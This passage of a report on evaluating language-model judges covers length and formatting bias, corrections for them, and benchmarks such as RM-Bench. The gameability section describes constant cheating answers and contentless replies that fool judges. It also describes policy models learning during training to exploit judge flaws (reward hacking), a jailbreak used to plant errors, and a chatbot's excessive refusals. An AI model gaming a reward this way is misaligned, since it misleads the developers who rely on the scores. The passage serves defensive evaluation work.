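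Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, using added elaboration instead of authorship as the feature. They fixed $c$ at different values and refitted the quality scores each time. The fit never changed, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software can still return an estimate of $c$, because such models usually include a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before the data come in. Theirs assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. With enough answers, the estimate is then close to

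$$\hat c \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad \phi_i = s_i + c\,x_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the apparent quality that the comparisons do reveal. For a yes-or-no feature, this ratio is simply the average apparent quality of the answers with the feature minus that of the answers without it. Applied to authorship, the method would count the whole average lead of the judge's own family as bias. That is a poor assumption for self-preference, because developers tend to choose strong models as judges, and strong models also tend to write better answers.

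In simulations, the correction helped only when the correlation between quality and the feature was below a limit of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. Above that limit, the correction removed real differences in quality and made the results worse.

One solution is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected model does. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on the correction for elaboration, repeatedly drawing labels at random. With ten or more labels, the rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although they put the upper limit on the true rate at 6 per cent. With 40 labels, it allowed the correction in only 59 per cent of the cases where elaboration was misleading the judge. The labels can come from people or from a stronger judge, but for self-preference a judge from the same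 family would be unsuitable because it could share the bias.

The other solution is to show the judge the same content with and without the feature. Xu and colleagues wrote a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and assumed that the two were equally good. Any preference between them, after allowing for order, then measures $c$ directly. The order-swap test and changing the author's name in a filename work on the same principle.

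A judge's own writing style is much harder to add or remove. Zheng and colleagues note that rephrasing an answer in another model's style may also change its quality, so the comparison would again mix style with quality. To tell whether a judge overrates its own style, a developer still needs human judgments or an answer key to determine which answers are better.

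## Length and style bias

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, because a longer answer may explain more. A judge that usually picks the longer of two answers is therefore not necessarily biased. Its preference for longer answers is a bias if it is stronger than people's, or if it persists when the extra words add nothing. The same applies to formatting, such as headings and lists.

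### When a taste for length is a bias

People's preference for longer answers varies with the setting. Chatbot Arena voters in 2024 tended to favour longer answers, and so did PRISM participants, despite that study's 50-word limit. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings had almost no correlation with length. The same judge could therefore favour longer answers less than Arena voters do but more than HelpSteer2's annotators do.

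A simple test for length bias uses pairs of answers that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken answers and found that every audio model it tested as a judge preferred the longer one. The bias had little effect on model rankings, whose correlation with human rankings stayed above 0.9. Pairs that people rated equally made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias didn't favor any particular model.

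Picking longer answers more often than people do can also raise a judge's agreement rate. Suppose that in every pair, 60 per cent of people prefer the longer answer. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with a random person 60 per cent of the time, the best possible rate. A judge that picks it at random 60 per cent of the time matches the human preference rate exactly, but agrees with a random person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. Choosing a judge by agreement rate can therefore favour one that exaggerates a mild human preference. If developers trained a chatbot on that judge's choices, the chatbot would learn that longer answers are always better, although 40 per cent of people prefer the shorter one in each pair.

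### The repeated-list test

The other approach is to lengthen an answer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased version in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed in 21 of 23 cases (91.3 per cent), and GPT-4 failed in 2 (8.7 per cent). All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical. With only 23 cases, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 per cent.

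GPT-4's good result on the repeated lists doesn't show that it was free of length bias, because saying everything twice is an unusually obvious fault. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) used a subtler test, with a prompt that adds redundant sentences throughout an answer while keeping its facts and style. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4 preferred long answers on trivial problems even when those answers were wrong. A later version of GPT-4 also strongly favored long answers on AlpacaEval.

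### What AlpacaEval's raw win rates rewarded

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard based on 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's developers randomized the order of the answers but didn't at first control for length, because people in the data they had analysed showed a preference for longer answers similar to the automated judge's. This was reasonable while AlpacaEval was a tool for developing one model. Once it became a public leaderboard, other developers could raise their scores by making their models give longer answers.

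Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model's win rate could rise when it was asked for longer answers. They told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to "Answer with as much detail as possible." GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 per cent with the first instruction and 64.3 per cent with the second. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7 to 24.4 per cent when it was asked for detail, which put it ahead of an older GPT-4 model that had been level with it.

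### Setting the length term to zero

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ are

$$\underbrace{(\theta_m - \theta_b)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

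The model term is the difference in the two models' general strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the length term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as 0.995. Lengthening an already long answer therefore has little effect. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction.

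After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculated the probability of a win on each instruction, and averaged the results. Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. Then

$$\text{raw} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.2 + 0.6)}} = 69\%, \qquad \text{corrected} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2}} = 55\%$$

If the model wrote short answers instead, with a length term of −0.6, its raw win rate would be 40 per cent, but its corrected rate would still be 55 per cent.

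The correction made real win rates much less sensitive to requests for longer or shorter answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
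| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Across the models tested, the normalized standard deviation of the win rate over the three prompts fell from about 25 to 10 per cent. The remaining differences may come from bias or from concise answers leaving out something useful.

The leaderboard also changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28 per cent longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. Open models trained on preference data fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

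The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters like length too, so a real improvement would suggest that the judge's preference for it was much stronger than theirs. Otherwise, removing that preference should not bring the judge closer to the voters. Setting the length term to zero also removes the part of the preference that voters share, so a partial correction might match their votes even better.

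A length correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9 per cent. Their final version limits how large $\phi$ can become, which reduced the figure to 12.2 per cent. The correction also doesn't prevent tricks unrelated to length, and even an answer with no content can score highly on AlpacaEval.

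### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the leaderboard: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their total:

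$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

The measure divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Rescaling the values then makes the features comparable.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an increase in length of one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists. In a study that measures only formatting, a preference for longer answers can therefore appear to be a preference for lists.

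Style control changed some ranks considerably.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

GPT-4o-mini's high position on Chatbot Arena surprised many people because it was a small, cheap model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that, in matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini characteristically used lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not the refusals.

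The original Arena leaderboard measures which answers people preferred, including any preference for their length or formatting. Style control estimates which model people would prefer if the answers were similar in length and formatting. Someone checking a judge against Arena has to decide which of the two rankings the judge should reproduce. A judge told to ignore length and formatting may match the original ranking less well because it followed that instruction.

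The list of features to adjust for has no natural end. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added emoji count and emotional tone, from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and Li warn that positive answers may also be better, in which case adjusting for tone would remove some real quality.

### Does the correction remove real quality?

A regression that corrects for length can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, except that it adds a useful worked explanation on half of the instructions. It wins 70 per cent of comparisons on that half and 50 per cent on the other half, where the answers are equally long, so its raw win rate is 60 per cent. Because the model wins more when its answers are longer, the regression attributes the whole gain to length and returns a corrected rate of 50 per cent, which gives the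 model no credit for its explanations.

As the previous section described, Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for one of its features. Length control estimates the effect of length by assuming that each model has one general score, adjusted for the instruction, rather than a separate score for each answer. It then attributes any remaining variation that correlates with length to length itself. This is reasonable when the extra text is padding, but not when it is explanation.

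LMSYS accepts the objection. It says that step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and better, and that settling the matter would require randomized trials.

The length-corrected win rate can be defended as a comparison between answers of equal length, which is legitimate to measure even if length sometimes helps. But most users care about how the answers compare as the models wrote them, because those are the versions they see.

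Correcting for length moved AlpacaEval's ranking slightly closer to the human one, so the correction probably did not remove mostly real quality. This supports length control for AlpacaEval, whose instructions are relatively simple, but not for proofs or medical advice, where the longer answer may be the complete one. Developers in those fields should look at the raw and corrected win rates together. If the two give different winners, developers can have people compare answers that differ only in length.

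### RM-Bench: wrong but well presented

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the regression by controlling correctness and style directly. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, safety, maths and code. For maths and code, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers.

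Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, every correct version is compared with every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them (easy), the styles match in three (normal), and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in three (hard).

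In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly mentions entanglement instead. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above the correct version's.

The table shows accuracy for four of the models that Liu and colleagues tested and for two newer models from *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The newer models are built on Qwen models and reason at length only when their first quick answers to a prompt disagree.

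| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Xue and colleagues, 7B | 79.5 | 71.3 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| Xue and colleagues, 14B | 82.9 | 77.7 | 68.5 | 76.4 |

Skywork had the best average in 2024, but when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it chose that answer more than half the time, as did 13 of the top 20 models. Skywork did worst on maths and code, where it chose the correct answer over a more elaborate wrong one only 28.4 and 30.7 per cent of the time, respectively. SOLAR, by contrast, did better when the correct answer was plainer.

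Skywork and the newer 7B model from Xue and colleagues both average 70.1, but the gap between easy and hard accuracy is 42 points for Skywork and 20 for the 7B model. We can estimate the preference for style as we estimated the order term in the previous section, by treating the accuracies as Bradley-Terry probabilities. For Skywork, half the sum of the easy and hard log-odds gives the advantage of being correct, about 1.0, and half the difference gives the advantage of being elaborate, about 1.1. By this rough measure, style mattered as much as correctness. For the 14B model, the figures are 1.2 for correctness and 0.4 for style.

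RM-Bench may exaggerate the role of style, because GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones. A summary of a maths solution can leave out steps, and a reward model might reasonably score it lower for that, but not lower than a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models can avoid length and style bias by scoring correctness and verbosity separately, as those trained on HelpSteer2 do. This didn't help much in the model they tested, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, because it couldn't reliably tell which answers were correct. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety section. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

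The researchers also tested whether four reward models' preference for style carried over to the chatbots trained with them. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat led to chatbots whose scores depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and the chatbots' performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Because the test used only four reward models, this is weak evidence that RM-Bench predicts chatbots' performance better than RewardBench does.

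### Length and formatting in newer judges

Some newer judges do not seem to favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), whose paper shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' paper, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. Another test compared two answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) and the other in plain prose. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues calculated for the same judges.

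| Judge | Preference for padded answer | Preference for Markdown | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

Of the five judges, only Claude Sonnet 4 noticeably preferred shorter answers. It chose the shorter answer on only six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The paper lists this preference as a finding for all five judges, but its scores contradict that. An earlier version of the analysis confused length with position, since the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs.

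A judge that penalised length itself would also fail to prefer complete answers to shortened ones. To check for this, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 per cent of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96 per cent, so it seems to penalise padding rather than length itself.

Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The largest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had correlations near zero, yet both clearly favoured padded answers in the other test. This is probably because MT-Bench answers differ in many ways besides length, whereas padded pairs differ in little else. The two tests also used different prompts, and Norman and colleagues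 tried only one prompt.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased either. If the longer MT-Bench answers were better on average, an unbiased judge would have a positive correlation, and a judge with a correlation near zero would be undervaluing long answers. To interpret the judge's correlation, we would need the same correlation for the human votes.

Formatting now looks like a bigger problem than length. Four of Soumik's five judges had a strong preference for Markdown, and for three of them it was far stronger than any preference for length. In Arena's human votes, length mattered much more than formatting. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose the Markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53 per cent of the time, and the other four judges 73 to 97 per cent. With so few pairs and people, 73 per cent is not clearly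 different from 57, but 97 per cent is.

Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No method reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging. A script can do this easily, but removing padding is harder because someone has to decide which words are padding.

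## Gameability: when answers are chosen to please the judge

The agreement rates discussed so far mostly come from answers that nobody wrote or selected to score well with the judge. Developers also use judges for best-of-N selection and for training chatbots. Both uses favour answers the judge overrates, so a flaw in the judge that is too rare to affect an agreement rate can determine which answers users see.

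### One answer in a hundred

Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers have a feature that makes the judge always prefer them, although people think these answers are worse. On all other pairs, the judge agrees with people 80 per cent of the time. In a random pair of answers, exactly one has the feature 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2 per cent of the time, and the judge is wrong on each of these pairs. Its overall agreement rate falls only from 80 to 78.4 per cent. A test would need about 2,400 comparisons for its margin of error to be as small as that drop.

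Now suppose the judge picks the best of $N$ answers to the same question. The chance that at least one of them has the feature is

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

which is 4 per cent for 4 answers, 15 per cent for 16 and 63 per cent for 100. With 100 answers to choose from, the judge therefore picks a bad one at least 63 per cent of the time, although its agreement rate on random pairs is still 78.4 per cent.

Some errors are harmless in selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. An error does damage when it rewards a feature that selection can pick out or training can increase.

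Even without a flaw of this kind, a judge can be worse at picking the best answer than its overall record suggests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge choose among four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

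Much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and a judge can give them all high scores without being able to tell which of the four is best. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures equals this within-prompt correlation, so the expected share was 27 per cent. The actual share was 21 per cent, and some of the shortfall may be due to ties, which occurred in 67 per cent of comparisons. When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, the share rose to 61 per cent.

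### A constant answer that beat real models

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program could top automatic leaderboards by giving the same irrelevant answer to every question. The team, which is not the one behind MT-Bench, tested this on three benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
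|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first-turn score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers designed this text to mislead the judge, without using the benchmarks' own questions. In their first attempts, the text was just self-praise or a claim to meet every criterion, and it won less than 1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Someone who tested the judge only with such crude attempts would have concluded that it was safe.

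Length control made the problem worse, because the constant answer was short and the correction raised its score for that. AlpacaEval's high correlation with Chatbot Arena did not reveal this weakness, because it was measured on models whose developers meant them to answer the questions.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old judge, so these figures don't show how a 2026 model would handle the same text. A benchmark's organisers can easily compare a model's answers and see whether it gives the same one to different questions. But Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that someone could use a language model to write cheating answers that are harder to spot.

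### Empty replies marked correct

Giving the judge a reference solution prevents many errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reject a reply that contains no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training a model on reasoning questions and using Qwen2.5-72B to check each answer against a reference. The judge kept marking the model's replies correct even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of stock phrases that might introduce a solution.

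The researchers then tested ten replies with no content, such as punctuation marks and introductory phrases, on five sets of questions. They also compared the judges' verdicts on 500 ordinary answers with their own majority verdicts.

| Judge | Kappa with people on ordinary answers | Contentless replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
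| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B have almost the same kappa, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the empty replies and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. The 500 ordinary answers couldn't show this difference because they were real attempts at the questions. Qwen2.5-72B also has a higher kappa than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, yet accepts empty replies five times as often.

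The researchers built their own defence, Master-RM-7B, by training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong. Each fragment was the first sentence of a solution. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since an earlier judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1 per cent of the empty replies. The fragments mattered more for the worst-case acceptance rate, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent.

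Prompting was less reliable. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the reply and the reference, worked well for maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero. On general reasoning, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

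Some newer judges are much better at rejecting empty replies. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of empty reply on seven open judges, using 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. xVerify, a small model built to check answers, accepted each kind on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems. These results cover maths answers with a reference solution, so they don't show how well the same models would resist manipulation when comparing essays.

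### When the score rises and quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of what happens when selection or training optimizes too hard for a score. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They used a smaller model's scores to choose among answers (best-of-N selection) or to train the model that wrote them, and checked the results against the gold model's scores.

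The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score's improvement over its starting point followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the score peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$.

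The gold standard in these experiments was itself a model, so they show how a score separates from a known target rather than how people would have reacted. The example of the constant error also shows that the curve isn't inevitable. Defences from this line of research include larger reward models and more training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback also slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

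*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures the same kind of failure against correct answers. A legal-reasoning model's training reward climbed while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work.

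Lyu and colleagues tested whether an audit before training can predict which flaw a model will exploit. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to produce contentless replies occasionally. They then trained it on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward, while a hidden program checked whether the answers were really correct. At each training step, the model wrote 256 answers. The researchers defined a reply's "exposure" as the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start:

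$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times P(\text{model produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

A reply that makes up 2 per cent of answers and that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up 0.5 per cent and that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.2. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the reply with the highest exposure took over first. The reply that the judge accepted most often took over first in only 6 of those runs.

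High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) of 97.9 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for the model its developers had built it from. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted common kinds of empty reply much more often.

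The model never learned to exploit a judge on easy problems. This training method rewards each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, an empty reply may be the only one the judge accepts, so the model learns a lot from it. The model learns less from an empty reply to an easy problem, because the judge also accepts several correct answers.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty replies because the original model almost never produced them (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without planting, nothing went wrong within 300 steps. Their results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a model will exploit first than of how often models exploit flaws in practice. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw shows that such exploitation can also happen unplanned.

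### Gaming Chatbot Arena

Developers can tailor answers to human voters too. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 in its launch statement, reproduced on Simon Willison's blog. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the version Meta released. LMArena, which ran Chatbot Arena, then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. They showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference".

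The released version did much worse, ranking behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Digital Watch, *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (summarized in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

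The voters presumably did prefer the experimental model's answers, so its score was misleading mainly because people couldn't use that model. But training or testing a judge on those votes would reward it for favoring long, cheerful answers as the voters did, even where a user wanted something else.

A developer can also raise a score by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each had received about 1,000 votes, the standard error of each score would have been about 11 points, and the highest score would on average have been about 22 points above the true level.

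To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that noise. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the calculation above gives about 14 for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each.

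Larger estimates are less reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It also argued that choosing a version that really is better is a legitimate use of a leaderboard.

The two sides also disagree about who could run private tests. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could run such tests. It also says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own policy and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

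Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead planned to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the mark once the released model had 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck from a score if the old votes don't count too heavily. But a model tailored to Arena's voters keeps any advantage from the tailoring, because the new votes come from the same kind of people.

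Access to Arena's data may help with such tailoring. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on Arena data would win more human votes, but it is another case where training raised a judge's score much more than it improved performance elsewhere.

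### What to add to a validation

A validation should include negative controls, which are answers that no judge should accept, such as an empty reply, a fluent answer to a different question, or one fixed text submitted for every question. Two identical answers are also a useful control for pairwise judges, because the only correct verdict is a tie.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is worth testing a judge with several kinds of answers. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie in all 40 trials with two identical ordinary answers, but picked a winner in all 40 trials with two empty ones. The empty trials all used the same prompt, so they show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

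Passing these controls doesn't make a judge useful, since one that rejected every answer would also pass. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted the fewest empty replies of its family, but its kappa with people was only 0.10. Usami and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem on 102 RewardBench 2 questions. Qwen2.5-32B never picked a winner between identical answers with either a neutral or a strict prompt, but it chose the better of two different answers 82 per cent of the time with the neutral prompt and only 59 per cent with the strict one. Tests should therefore also include pairs with a clear winner. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) can generate some of these tests automatically, for example by reversing an answer's meaning to see whether the verdict changes.

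Passing a few controls is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. If a judge accepts none of 100 bad answers, its true acceptance rate could still be 3 per cent. A training run like those of Lyu and colleagues produces 76,800 answers, so a flaw that appears in one answer in a thousand would come up about 77 times. Before training, a developer can follow their method by sampling a few thousand answers from the starting model and looking for types of bad answer that the judge accepts.

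Validation also needs to include answers selected by the judge or produced by a model trained against it. For best-of-N, people can compare the judge's choice with a random answer to the same question, without knowing which is which. Suppose they prefer the judge's choice 65 per cent of the time when it comes from 4 answers, 70 per cent when it comes from 16, and 55 per cent when it comes from 100. The developer should stop at about 16, even if the judge's scores keep rising. For training, the same comparison at several points in the run can show when to stop.

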